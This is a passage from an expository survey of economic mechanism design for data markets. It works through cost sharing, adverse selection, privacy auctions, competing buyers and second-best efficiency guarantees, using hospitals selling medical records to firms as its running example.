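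Exclusion removes the problem. Suppose one year of records costs 1, two years cost 4 and three years cost 9, and three firms ask for one, two and three years. All three split the cost of the first year, the two firms that want a second year split the extra 3, and the last firm pays the remaining 5. In total, the firms pay 0.33, 1.83 and 6.83. Moulin proves that everyone prefers this rule to the one that produces only the smallest request. The rule assumes that each additional year costs more than the one before, which is a weakness for data because much of the expense of a medical archive, such as the legal review, comes before the first record is ready.

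### Few buyers, several datasets

In a small market, there can be good reason to charge one firm more than another for the same copy. Meisner and Pillath (2025), in *Monetizing digital content with network effects*, study a profit-maximising seller who can make a digital product at a fixed cost. They have online creators in mind, but the model also fits a hospital selling records to a handful of potential buyers. Suppose two firms have values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and producing the records costs 0.8. A firm's virtual value is then twice its value minus 1, and the seller does best to produce the records if the firms' positive virtual values add up to at least 0.8. If the firms' values are 0.95 and 0.7, their virtual values are 0.9 and 0.4. The first firm's virtual value covers the cost alone, so the second pays only the ordinary monopoly price of 0.5. The second firm's virtual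 value falls 0.4 short, so the first pays 0.7, the lowest value at which its own virtual value makes up the difference.

Meisner and Pillath show that the seller can get the same result by letting users choose to pay extra, as websites do with tips and donations. As the audience grows, the extra payments no longer serve a purpose and a posted price becomes optimal.

A platform that sells many datasets also faces a computational problem. Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets*, assume that the platform knows every buyer's value and budget and charges everyone the same price per record. For ordinary goods in this setting, the prices at which supply equals demand maximise revenue and a computer can find them quickly, but neither holds for data.

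In one example, a single buyer has a value and budget of 2, and every other buyer has a value and budget of 1.9. If supply is defined to equal demand when at least one buyer wants exactly the whole dataset, the price has to be 2. Only one buyer pays that price, so the platform earns 2. At a price of 1.9, every buyer would pay, and the platform would earn 190 from a hundred buyers.

With one dataset, the platform only has to try each buyer's value as the price. With many, the possible combinations of prices multiply, and money a buyer spends on one dataset is no longer available for another. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that approximating the best revenue beyond a certain accuracy is computationally intractable. They offer fast methods that guarantee half of the best revenue when datasets arrive one at a time, and about 63% when the platform knows them all in advance. Personal prices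 would avoid the waste in the example with a hundred buyers, but when values are private, such prices would bring back buyers' incentive to understate what the data is worth to them.

### Buying and selling as a group

The other way to pay for data worth more than it costs is to take away the individual right to refuse. Xu, Zhang and Conitzer (2023), in *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups*, model a trade between $n$ buyers and $n$ sellers in which either everybody trades or nobody does, every buyer pays the same amount, and every seller receives the same amount. Their example is a football club that wants to use another club's field, with the price passed on in membership fees. For data, the buyers could be firms in a consortium that wants a joint licence from an association of clinics.

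If a buyer's value is higher on average than a seller's cost, a simple rule works: always trade at the midpoint of the two averages. Nobody can influence the price or the decision, so nobody has a reason to lie. As the groups grow, the chance that the trade is a mistake shrinks exponentially, and so does the chance that either group loses overall. In simulations with bell-shaped distributions, an average value of 0.6 and an average cost of 0.4, groups of five achieved 99% of the possible gains, but both groups gained only 80% of the time. With a hundred members on each side, both figures were nearly 100%. When the averages were 0.51 and 0.49, groups of a hundred achieved 87% of the possible gains, and both groups gained in only about half of the trades.

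If the average value is no higher than the average cost, no truthful rule comes close to efficiency, however large the groups. Xu and colleagues show that a deterministic truthful rule with an exactly balanced budget has to fix its price in advance and then hold something like a vote on it. A vote shows how many members would accept the price but not how much each would gain or lose, so the rule cannot identify the occasional cases in which the buyers' total value exceeds the sellers' total cost. The possible gain per member in such a market shrinks to zero as the groups grow, so the sums at stake are small.

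This result is compatible with Mailath and Postlewaite's apparently opposite one because the two differ in who can refuse. Xu and colleagues require only that each group gains in total. Suppose a consortium of firms with values uniform between 0 and 1 wants records that cost 3/8 per firm, more than any access fee could raise. At the midpoint price of 7/16, the consortium gains 1/16 per member and the hospital covers its cost. But the 44% of members with values below 7/16 pay more than the data is worth to them, and would leave if they could. Such a consortium has to bind its members before they know their values, as Gollapudi and colleagues do with fixed fees.

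## Hidden quality, privacy costs and rival buyers

In every market discussed so far, each party's private information has concerned only its own payoff. This assumption often fails for data. A hospital may know that many of its diagnoses are miscoded, which makes its records worth less to the buyer. A patient who asks a high price for a medical record may thereby reveal an illness. A firm that buys records may use them to take customers from another buyer. Hidden quality and privacy costs can prevent trade even when only the sellers have private information. Rivalry between buyers changes which trades are worth making.

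### A seller who knows the quality

Suppose the quality $q$ of a hospital's records is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the hospital knows it. Supplying the records costs the hospital $q$, because better records take longer to clean and would fetch more in later deals. The records are worth $1.5q$ to the firm, so trade is always worthwhile.

At a price of 0.6, hospitals with quality up to 0.6 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.3, which is worth 0.45 to the firm, so the firm loses 0.15 on average. A lower price doesn't help, because the best of the remaining hospitals then stop selling. At any price $p$, the records on offer are worth only $0.75p$ on average, so the firm never buys.

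Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes the same effect in the sale of used cars, where sellers know a car's condition and buyers do not. Economists call it *adverse selection*. When only the hospital's cost was private, the platform could offer the hospital a price equal to the firm's known value and get every worthwhile trade. Here it cannot, because the firm's value depends on something only the hospital knows.

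A fixed price is only one possible rule, but no other rule does better. According to Ausubel and colleagues, Samuelson (1984), in *Bargaining under asymmetric information*, and Myerson a year later worked out what any rule can achieve in this setting. Let $g(c)$ be the firm's value for the records of a hospital with cost $c$, and $x(c)$ the probability that this hospital sells. A truthful and voluntary rule needs no subsidy only if $x$ never rises with the cost and

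$$E\big[(g(c) - \psi(c))\,x(c)\big] \ge 0,$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the virtual cost. This is the test from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, except that the firm's full value replaces its virtual value, because the firm has no private information and needs no rent. In the example the virtual cost is $2q$ and the value is $1.5q$. Every trade makes the sum more negative, so the only feasible rule is never to trade. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the firm's value must be at least twice the hospital's cost before any trade can happen.

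An outside body could restore trade by paying hospitals 1 for their records and charging the firm 0.75, the records' average value to it. The subsidy of 0.25 per sale would equal the average gain from trade. A cheaper option is for the platform to audit the archives and turn away the worst third. The rest are worth 1 to the firm on average, and every remaining hospital sells at a price of 1. Before the cost of the audit, the market then captures eight ninths of the possible gains without a subsidy.

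Adverse selection may also be weaker for data than for cars. Selling a car means giving it up, so a better car always costs its owner more to sell. A hospital keeps its records, and a well-run hospital may have both cleaner records and lower costs. Suppose a hospital with quality $q$ has a cost of $1 - q$ instead of $q$. A price of 0.6 then attracts the hospitals with quality of at least 0.4. These are exactly the hospitals whose data is worth at least as much to the firm as it costs them to sell, and the firm gains an average of 0.45 per purchase.

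### When subsidies cannot help

Suppose each sale by the hospital with a cost of $q$ also needs a legal review that costs 0.2. Trade is then worthwhile only if the quality is above 0.4. But truthfulness requires that a hospital with a higher cost sell no more often than one with a lower cost, and here only the costlier records are worth trading. No payments can make the rule "trade only if quality is above 0.4" truthful, however large the subsidy.

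Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, study when this happens in general. They require only efficiency and Bayesian truthfulness, not budget balance or voluntary participation. Their answer depends on whether one number can summarise each party's information.

If it can, they require a ranking condition. The condition compares two rankings of the possible outcomes, one by how much a rise in a party's number adds to that party's own payoff and the other by how much it adds to everyone's payoffs together. If the two rankings agree for every party, an efficient and truthful rule exists. Apart from the price, a unit of quality in the legal review example adds 1 to the hospital's payoff if it keeps the records and nothing if it sells them. It adds 1 to the total if the hospital keeps them and 1.5 if it sells. Keeping ranks first for the hospital but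 selling ranks first for the total, so the condition fails.

Truthful and efficient trade fails far more often when a party knows several separate things. Suppose a hospital privately knows both its cost and the share of its diagnoses that carry the wrong code, and the errors matter only to the firm. Two hospitals with the same cost but different error rates have identical incentives, so if one report led to a better deal, both would make it. The platform could pay 4 so that hospitals with a cost of exactly 4 are indifferent between selling and not selling, and they might then reveal their error rates, but hospitals with any other cost would not be indifferent. When costs vary continuously, the chance of a sale therefore cannot depend on the error rate, although efficiency requires it to.

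Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem covers information that affects its owner as well. Suppose the firm will use the records to build either a triage tool or a billing tool, which the hospital will then use. Only the hospital knows how well its records suit each purpose. A unit of suitability for triage is worth 1 to the hospital and 3 to the firm, and a unit of suitability for billing is worth 1 to each.

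| Suitability for triage | Suitability for billing | Hospital's own preference | Total value of triage tool | Total value of billing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | billing, by 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | billing, by 2 | 20 | 14 |

The firm should build the billing tool with the first hospital's records and the triage tool with the second's. But both hospitals would pay the same for the billing tool, so the platform cannot tell them apart.

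For any two outcomes $k$ and $k'$ that both have some chance of happening, let $a_k$ and $a_{k'}$ be what a unit of the party's information adds to its own payoff, and $A_k$ and $A_{k'}$ what it adds to the total. Efficiency is compatible with truthfulness only if

$$\frac{a_k}{a_{k'}} = \frac{A_k}{A_{k'}}.$$

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the equation fails. It holds if each party's information affects only that party, which is when VCG payments work, or if each party's information affects everybody equally. Otherwise it holds only by coincidence, because almost any small change in the weights breaks it.

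The theorem assumes that the parties' information is independent and varies continuously, and that payoffs are linear in information and money. Jehiel and Moldovanu regard independence as the most restrictive of these assumptions and suspect that some efficient rules would exist if the information were correlated. Like the earlier side bets on a hospital's cost, such rules may need unlimited payments.

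This impossibility is separate from Myerson and Satterthwaite's. It needs only one party with the wrong kind of information, and it remains even if a government covers any deficit. The two problems compound each other when both are present. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) starts from earlier proofs that two parties generally can't trade efficiently, voluntarily and truthfully when each one's valuation depends on the other's information.

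### How much hidden information does to a price

A posted price is normally safe because each side only has to compare it with its own valuation. Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* that this comparison is not enough when each side's valuation depends on the other's information. A hospital's answer matters only if the firm accepts, so the hospital should judge the price as if the firm had already accepted, and the firm should likewise assume that the hospital has accepted. Each then revises its valuation based on the other's likely answer, and sometimes no stable pair of strategies exists.

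The paper measures how much of a party's expected valuation comes from its own information, and examines whether some rule can always secure a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare. Welfare is the value of the item to whoever ends up with it, so it includes the seller's value when no trade happens. If the seller knows its own valuation fully, the fraction that can be guaranteed is proportional to the share of the buyer's expected value that comes from the buyer's own information. If that share is a tenth, there are markets in which no truthful rule without a subsidy can secure more than 15% of the best possible welfare.

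The results are worse when the seller lacks some of the information that determines its own valuation. A hospital's legal exposure depends on what the firm plans to do with the records and how well it will protect them, which the firm knows better than the hospital. If the firm accepts a high price, the hospital may infer that the planned use is more intrusive than it expected. Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues show that even if only a small part of the seller's valuation depends on the buyer's information, there are markets in which no rule guarantees any fixed share of welfare. These are worst cases, and when each valuation rises linearly with both parties' information, a well-chosen posted price guarantees a constant share.

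Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, instead study the gains from trade under a simpler procedure that real sellers use, in which the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. Each party's valuation is the quality multiplied by its own private factor, so the market has private information on both sides as well as hidden quality.

In one example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and each private factor anywhere from ½ to 1. An audit tells the hospital only whether its quality is below some threshold. In one equilibrium, the firm treats every offer as a sign of a bad audit. Hospitals with good audits then cannot get a price that covers their costs, so only hospitals with bad audits sell. If the threshold is 0.1, this equilibrium achieves only 0.75% of the possible gains. Other equilibria in the same market achieve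 a constant share of the gains whatever the threshold, so the loss depends on what firms expect.

Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that rare bad news is the main obstacle. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the seller receives its most pessimistic signal. If the buyer has no information about quality, and the distributions of quality and of the private factors meet some regularity conditions, every equilibrium achieves at least

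$$\frac{\pi^2}{4e}$$

of the possible gains. The guarantee is small even when bad news is common, at about 2.3% for $\pi = ½$, but its dependence on $\pi$ cannot be improved. Halving the probability cuts the guarantee to a quarter, because the hospitals that still sell are rarer and their records are worse. If the buyer has information too, the guarantee also shrinks in proportion to the probability of its most optimistic signal. A hospital that learns only of rare and severe defects may therefore find it harder to sell its records than one that learns of common and mild ones.

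### Showing the data without giving it away

A firm could judge the quality of the records by inspecting them before it buys, but it may then have a copy and no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, describe the resulting dilemma. The buyer cannot check a quality score that the seller reports, but letting the buyer compute the score gives the data away.

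Their remedy is secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The hospital enters its records, the firm enters its test, and both learn only the score. In one of their examples, Instagram has a list of users interested in photography and Amazon wants to advertise cameras. The two companies could compute how many Amazon customers are on the list without revealing any names.

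A dishonest hospital might still score one dataset and deliver another. To prevent this, the protocol checks a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data does. Checking every record takes longer as the dataset grows, so Peng and colleagues also offer a version that checks a sample. The firm can use the hash to confirm that it received the records it tested, but not that they describe real patients.

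Peng and colleagues find that, under a posted price, a reliable score makes both sides better off and ensures that the buyer never loses from a purchase. The score does not remove the two-sided problem, because the firm's value for data with a given score and the hospital's cost are still private.

The firm could instead pay by results if somebody can measure the data's value after the sale. In the example with a cost of $q$ and a value of $1.5q$, it could promise the hospital 80% of the value the firm realises. The hospital receives $1.2q$, the firm keeps $0.3q$, and every trade happens without a subsidy or an audit. But a firm that measures the value itself will understate it. In the marketplace of Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, the platform trains the model, so it can measure accuracy itself, but not what that accuracy is worth to the firm in money. Kunimoto and Zhang study a related mechanism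 with two stages of reports, in which honesty must be an equilibrium at both.

### What free samples cost

Sellers can reveal the quality of their data by giving away a small part of it as free samples. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study sellers who decide how many samples to give away before a buyer arrives, when they don't yet know how good their data will be for that buyer. The buyer uses the samples to estimate how noisy each seller's data is, then runs the procurement auction described earlier. The seller with the lowest product of virtual cost and expected variance now wins, and the amount bought is also proportional to the square root of that variance.

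Suppose a seller's variance is equally likely to be 1 or 4, so the buyer expects 2.5 without any samples. If the buyer learns from samples that the variance is 1, the seller is more likely to win but sells 37% less data, because the buyer needs fewer observations to reach the accuracy it wants. If the buyer learns that the variance is 4, the seller can beat a rival that gave no samples only if the rival's virtual cost is at least 60% higher than its own.

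These risks can outweigh the benefits. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find that, for any number of sellers, there are conditions under which it is an equilibrium for no seller to offer free samples. But with enough sellers, the only equilibrium is for all of them to offer the maximum, since a seller that offers less will almost certainly lose to a rival with low costs and visibly good data. In simulations they also find equilibria between these extremes, sometimes several for the same market.

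Competition therefore solves the quality problem for common kinds of data better than for a rare archive with one owner. The model also assumes that sellers cannot pick their best records as samples, and that buyers use the samples only to judge quality. If buyers could keep the samples for their own estimates, the seller could no longer sell them those records.

### When an asking price reveals the data

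In the example with a cost of $q$, a hospital that reports its cost truthfully also reveals its quality. With personal data, a reported cost can reveal the data itself.

Suppose a platform pays patients for the use of their records, and 10% of the patients have a stigmatized diagnosis. Of those patients, 80% would demand a high price, compared with 10% of everyone else. Even before the platform buys any records, an observer who learns a patient's asking price can revise the estimated chance of the diagnosis from 10% to 47% if the price is high, or to 2.4% if it is low.

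Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, were the first to study auctions for privacy. They measure privacy loss with *differential privacy*, under which a computation has privacy level $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A patient with a private cost factor $v$ loses $v\varepsilon$, and the platform adds random noise to its statistics to keep $\varepsilon$ low. If cost factors are unrelated to the data, an auction can buy records within a budget while giving patients reason to take part and report their cost factors truthfully.

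Ghosh and Roth conclude that when people's privacy costs are related to their data, no direct mechanism can in general compensate them for the privacy they lose through their own reports. *Privacy Auctions for Recommender Systems* (2011) restates the theorem to say that when privacy costs correlate with the data, no direct mechanism can be voluntary, differentially private and more than trivially accurate at once.

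A short argument shows why, if cost factors can be arbitrarily high and outsiders may see the payments. The privacy guarantee must now cover a patient's cost as well as the diagnosis, since either can reveal the other. Changing the reported cost can therefore change the patient's expected payment by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Let $P$ be the expected payment to a patient who reports a cost of zero. A patient with cost factor $v$ receives at most $e^{\varepsilon}P$ and needs at least $v\varepsilon$, so

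$$v\varepsilon \le e^{\varepsilon}P \quad \text{for every } v.$$

With no upper limit on $v$, this holds only if $\varepsilon$ is zero. The statistic the platform publishes then cannot depend on any patient's record. Excluding expensive patients doesn't help, because the exclusion depends on their cost and so reveals it.

If costs have a known maximum, the platform can collect useful data but has to overpay. Suppose the highest possible cost factor is $1,000, the average is $50 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The most reluctant patient needs $100, so by the same argument every patient's expected payment must be at least $90. For 10,000 patients, the platform pays more than $900,000 to cover privacy costs of $50,000.

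This impossibility arises even when the buyer has no private information. Ghosh and Roth consider a single analyst who buys from a population, and leave a market with several competing analysts as an open question. They also assume that a hospital or another administrator already holds the data, so the impossibility does not depend on patients lying about their diagnoses.

### Weaker guarantees for private data

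Correlation does less damage if the platform knows its exact form. Suppose privacy costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100 among patients with the diagnosis, and from $0 to $20 among everyone else. The hospital could offer all patients the same contract, paying $50 to those with the diagnosis and $10 to those without. Half of each group accepts, so a patient's decision reveals nothing about the diagnosis, and the share of patients with the diagnosis is the same in the sample as among all patients. The hospital already knows each diagnosis, so it can pay the right amount, provided it keeps the payments secret.

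*Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) also addresses correlated costs. *A Survey on Data Pricing* (2020) describes Fleischer and Lyu's solution as similar to a posted price, and notes that proper compensation is in general impossible if the correlation is not known beforehand. If the contract in the example were based on a mistaken correlation, and the costs of patients with the diagnosis actually ran up to $200, only a quarter of them would accept. They would make up 5% of the sample instead of 10%, and a refusal would raise the estimated chance of the diagnosis from 10% to 14%.

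*Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints* (Zhang, Beltran and Liu, 2020) avoids the problem by assuming that a person's price for releasing their data is unrelated to the data itself. Each person sets a privacy requirement that the platform must meet and reports a price. The auction is truthful, voluntary and within budget on average. Its assumption may be reasonable for film ratings, but it is hard to defend for medical records.

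Privacy costs can also depend on how many firms buy. The last section treated an extra copy as free, but each additional firm that holds a medical record could leak it. In *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (Sen, Wang and Ziani, 2024), a person's privacy cost grows in proportion to the number of buyers, and people join a platform for its services rather than for payment. Suppose these services are worth 2 to each person, the privacy cost per buyer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across people, and every buyer purchases all the data. Everyone joins if there are two buyers, but only 20% join if there are ten.

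A cost per copy gives the platform a reason to charge each buyer, but the charges do not cover the cost of preparing the data. Suppose the records that cost 6 to prepare and are worth 4 to each of three firms also carry a privacy cost of 1 per copy. VCG now charges each firm 1. If the platform knows the costs, it collects 3 and has to pay 9, so it still loses the 6 spent on preparation.

### Buyers who compete

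Two firms that sell rival diagnostic products may each want the hospital's records partly to keep the other from having them. Economists call the effect of one buyer's purchase on another an *externality*, and many models leave it out. In *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a buyer's value depends only on how much the data improves its own estimates.

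In the following example, supplying the records costs the hospital 2, however many firms receive them. The table shows how each firm's profit changes.

| Who gets the records | Firm A | Firm B | Total after the hospital's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | −2 | 6 |
| B only | −3 | 7 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Copies are free, but it is efficient to give the records to firm A alone. At any access fee up to 4, firm B buys them too. At a fee of 4, B ends up losing 2, but it pays anyway because it would also lose 2 if A had the records and it did not. A fee between 4 and 10 would lead to the efficient outcome, but the platform can set such a fee only if it knows what each firm would lose to the other.

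VCG does not require this knowledge because a firm can report its value for every row of the table, including its loss when only its rival buys.

Rivalry between buyers can also remove the platform's deficit. If A stays away, the platform sells to B, and B and the hospital together gain 5. If A takes part, B and the hospital together lose 4, so A pays the difference of 9. B pays nothing because it does not change the outcome. The hospital receives 8, the highest cost at which it would still make the sale, and the platform gains 1. If the firms did not compete and valued the records at 10 and 7, both would get a copy and pay nothing, and the platform would owe the hospital 17. Competing buyers pay for exclusivity, as they would for a scanner that only one of them can own.

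The platform earns this revenue only because it can sell to one firm when the other refuses. B ends up 2 worse off than if the market did not exist, and it cannot avoid the loss by staying away. If either firm could instead block the sale by refusing, even a firm with no use for the records would need compensation for its rival's purchase, 3 for A and 2 for B, and the platform would lose 4. Rivalry can therefore ease the two-sided problem, but how much depends on whether the firms have a veto.

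Efficient truthful trade can also be impossible when the harm to one firm depends on something its rival knows. Suppose only A knows how skilled its engineers are, and each unit of skill raises A's profit from the records by 1 and B's loss by 0.5. The total still rises with A's skill, so the ranking condition holds and an efficient truthful rule exists. If each unit instead raises B's loss by 1.2, efficiency may require the platform to sell to A when its engineers are mediocre and refuse when they are excellent. No truthful rule can do this, because A will pay more when its engineers are more skilled. This remains true even if the hospital's cost is public and a subsidy is available.

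A single measure of skill is a simplification. Jehiel and Moldovanu use the example of licences for an innovation, where one number can't represent both a firm's fixed and marginal costs because they affect competition differently. A firm whose marginal cost falls can undercut its rivals, while one whose fixed cost falls may earn the same extra profit without taking any customers. Both firms would then bid the same for the hospital's records, but only the first would harm the other buyers.

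## How much trade can be saved

A platform that requires truthfulness, voluntary participation and budget balance has to give up some worthwhile trades. Fan and colleagues claim that efficiency can be arbitrarily poor in any such market. But their argument covers only Groves payments, and a platform that gives up some worthwhile trades does not have to use them. Whether the claim is true depends on what the platform knows about valuations, how strictly it applies the conditions, and whether it sells one copy of the data or many.

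Most of the results below give the share of the first-best gains from trade that a rule achieves. Some instead give the share of first-best welfare, which also counts the cost a hospital avoids by keeping its records. If the firm's value is 10 and the hospital's cost is 8, a platform that never trades achieves 80% of the welfare and none of the gains. A guaranteed share of the gains implies at least the same share of welfare, but the reverse is false.

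### A platform without priors

*Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (Dütting, Fusco and colleagues, 2020) proves that a platform without priors cannot guarantee any fixed share of welfare, however small. The argument resembles the four-type proof, except that the platform is required to achieve only a fraction of the efficient welfare.

If the platform promises half, it must trade whenever the firm's value is more than twice the hospital's cost. If the cost is 2, every firm with a value above 4 must get the records, and they must all again pay the same price. A firm with a value just above 4 has to accept that price, so the price is at most 4.

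If the firm's value is 10, every hospital with a cost below 5 must sell, and all of them must receive the same amount. That amount must be at least 5, or some hospitals with costs just below 5 would refuse. So when the value is 10 and the cost is 2, the platform pays out at least 5 and takes in at most 4.

The platform also cannot guarantee a smaller share of the maximum welfare. If it promises a share $1/k$, the firm pays at most $kc$ and the hospital receives at least $v/k$, so the platform loses money whenever $v$ is more than $k^2c$. Without a prior, it cannot rule out such a pair of valuations. Dütting and colleagues extend the proof to rules that use lotteries. The platform cannot guarantee a share of the gains from trade either, because that would guarantee the same share of welfare. Fan and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for a platform that knows nothing about valuations.

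If the platform knows only that both valuations lie between 1 and 16, it can post a random price that is equally likely to fall in each doubling of that range, such as 1 to 2 or 4 to 8. This keeps at least 59% of the maximum possible welfare for every pair of valuations.

A single past observation also helps. Suppose the platform has seen one cost $s$ from the same distribution as the hospital's cost $c$, and posts $s$ as the price. Dütting and colleagues prove that this keeps at least half of the optimal welfare on average, whatever the firm's value. The observed cost and the true cost are equally likely to be the higher of the two, and when the observed cost is higher, the hospital accepts. Writing $(z)^+$ for $z$ when it is positive and zero otherwise, the expected gains are at least

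$$\tfrac12 E[(v-c)^+] - \tfrac12 E[(s-c)^+].$$

The last term is at most half the hospital's average cost. Welfare is the average cost plus the gains, so at least half of the optimal welfare remains.

The result extends to several hospitals, with one observed cost for each, if their datasets are not worth more together than separately and each dataset goes to a single buyer. No deterministic rule that uses only one observed cost can guarantee more than half. A price above twice the observed cost loses the sale if the hospital's cost never varies and the firm values the records at just under that price. But if the hospital's cost is equally likely to be any number in a long list 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, a price of at most twice the observed cost is always below the next cost up. The hospital then refuses whenever its actual cost is higher than the observed one, which happens almost half the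 time.

Guaranteeing a share of the gains requires some information about the firm as well. If values and costs follow the same distribution, posting one random draw from it as the price achieves, on average, exactly half of the first-best gains, whatever the distribution. The price, cost and value are then independent draws, and trade happens only when the price is above the cost and below the value, which is one of six equally likely orderings. The gain in that case is the distance between the lowest and highest of the three draws, which averages 1.5 times the distance between two random draws. The rule therefore yields a quarter of the average distance between two draws, while first-best trade yields half of it.

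A platform that wants a profit can take two draws, charge the firm the higher one and pay the hospital the lower one. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) shows that this rule keeps only about 7/24 (29%) of the first-best gains in some markets, and 30% when valuations are uniform.

All of these rules require observations from comparable sellers. A platform that has licensed many sets of ordinary billing records may have them, but one selling its first archive of rare-disease records does not.

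### At least half with known priors

Liu and colleagues prove that if the platform knows the priors, and these are independent, the second best always keeps at least half of the first-best gains from trade. They also prove that no higher share can be guaranteed. Earlier work had only placed the guaranteed share between 32% and 74%.

Liu and colleagues start from the same Lagrangian that Myerson and Satterthwaite used to find the second best. If $T(x)$ is the expected gains under a trading rule $x$, and $B(x)$ the largest average surplus the platform can earn with it, the Lagrangian puts a price $\lambda$ on each dollar of surplus or deficit:

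$$\text{second best} = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_x\ \big[\,T(x) + \lambda B(x)\,\big].$$

A rule that runs a deficit scores badly when $\lambda$ is high, and one that gives up gains to run a surplus scores badly when $\lambda$ is low. To prove the theorem, it is enough to find, for each $\lambda$, a rule that scores at least half of the first-best gains, whether or not that rule breaks even.

Liu and colleagues show that, for a given $\lambda$ and distribution of costs, the platform can choose the rule before it learns the distribution of firms' values. Since all the firms might have the same value, the rule has to pass a separate test for each possible value. The gains from a firm's trades are multiplied by $1 + \lambda$, and then the information rents are subtracted, both those that go to hospitals that could have claimed a higher cost and those that go to the firm because it could have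 claimed a lower value. The result must be at least half of the gains the firm could create.

Liu and colleagues build the rule starting from the lowest value. In their example, $\lambda$ is 1 and the hospital's cost is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A firm with a value of 1 can create a gain only with a hospital whose cost is 0. This trade counts twice, so a 25% chance of trade is enough to reach half.

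A firm that values the records at 2 creates a gain of 2 by trading with a zero-cost hospital, or 1 by trading with a hospital whose cost is 1. Its possible gains average 0.4, so the target is 0.2. Trading with zero-cost hospitals with probability $x$ adds $0.4x$ to the firm's score. But the firm could claim a value of 1 and get the records a quarter of the time, so the platform must leave it a rent of 0.025. The score must therefore reach $0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225$, which requires $x = 0.225/0.4$, or about 56%.

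| Firm's value | Chance of trade if cost is 0 | Chance of trade if cost is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 0 |
| 3 | 97% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 34% |

Each step uses the cheapest hospitals first. But every added trade increases the rents of firms with higher values, which makes their tests harder to pass, so the procedure might run out of hospitals that can help. Liu and colleagues prove that this never happens when the target is half. If it did, there would be a shortest list of costs for which the procedure fails. They show that deleting one cost from that list leaves a shorter list for which it still fails, a contradiction. The target is half because, in the most demanding case, the required probability of trade with the cheapest hospital is the target multiplied by a number that can come arbitrarily close to 2. With any higher target, that probability could exceed 1.

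### The worst market

Liu and colleagues show that half is the limit by constructing markets in which almost no pair should trade. In one version, scaled to valuations between 0 and 12, 1% of firms value the records at 12, 2% at 3 or more, and 4% at 0.75 or more, while nearly all firms value them at close to 0. Costs mirror these values, so 1% of hospitals have a cost of 0 and nearly all the others have costs close to 12.

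A trade between a firm with a value of 12 and a hospital with a cost of 0 earns the platform 12. If the hospital's cost is 0 but the firm has a lower value $b$, the trade creates a gain of $b$ and costs the platform about $b$ in rents to firms with higher values. If the firm's value is below 12 and the hospital's cost is above 0, the trade creates a gain of less than 12 and costs the platform more than 24.

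The platform therefore uses its earnings from the best pairs to pay for trades in which one party is of the best type. It can pay for trades between a zero-cost hospital and a firm with a value of at least 3, or between a firm with a value of 12 and a hospital with a cost of at most 9. This second-best rule yields a gain of 24 per 10,000 pairs, about 65% of the first-best gain of 37. Most of the loss comes from pairs just outside these limits.

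In this version, the chance that a value is at least $b$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt b$. If it falls in proportion to $1/b^{0.9}$, the second best keeps only about 51% once the best types are rare enough, and this share approaches half as the exponent approaches 1. A platform whose members have good reason to trade is far from this case. With uniform valuations, for example, the second best keeps 84%.

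### When the guarantee is higher

Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) show in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* that the guarantee rises under milder priors. For example, if the firm's value has a *monotone hazard rate*, the second best keeps at least 72.5% of the first-best gains, whatever the distribution of costs. A monotone hazard rate means that as a price rises, each further dollar drives away at least as large a share of the remaining buyers as the last one did. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions satisfy this condition, but the worst-case markets do not.

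If each side has only two possible valuations, the guarantee is 8/9. If only one side does, it is 4/5. Individual markets can do much better. In the earlier example, the firm's value is 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 4, while the hospital's cost is 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 6. Efficient trade there leaves the platform 0.9 short of breaking even. The platform can close the gap by refusing one in ten trades between a firm with a value of 10 and a hospital with a cost of 6, and one in ten between a firm with a value of 4 and a hospital with a cost of 0. These refusals lose less than 1% of the gains from trade.

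A small subsidy also improves the worst case. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* finds that the guarantee rises from 50% to 56.6% if an outside party covers an average deficit of 1% of the first-best gains. A 10% subsidy raises it to about 73.5%. Guaranteeing full efficiency for all priors requires a subsidy equal to the first-best gains.

The same paper proves that the guarantee of half holds with any number of buyers and sellers, if each buyer buys at most once and each seller sells at most once. It also holds when the platform restricts which trades can happen together, as long as cancelling a trade is always allowed. These conditions fit exclusive licences, but not a dataset that a hospital copies for many firms.

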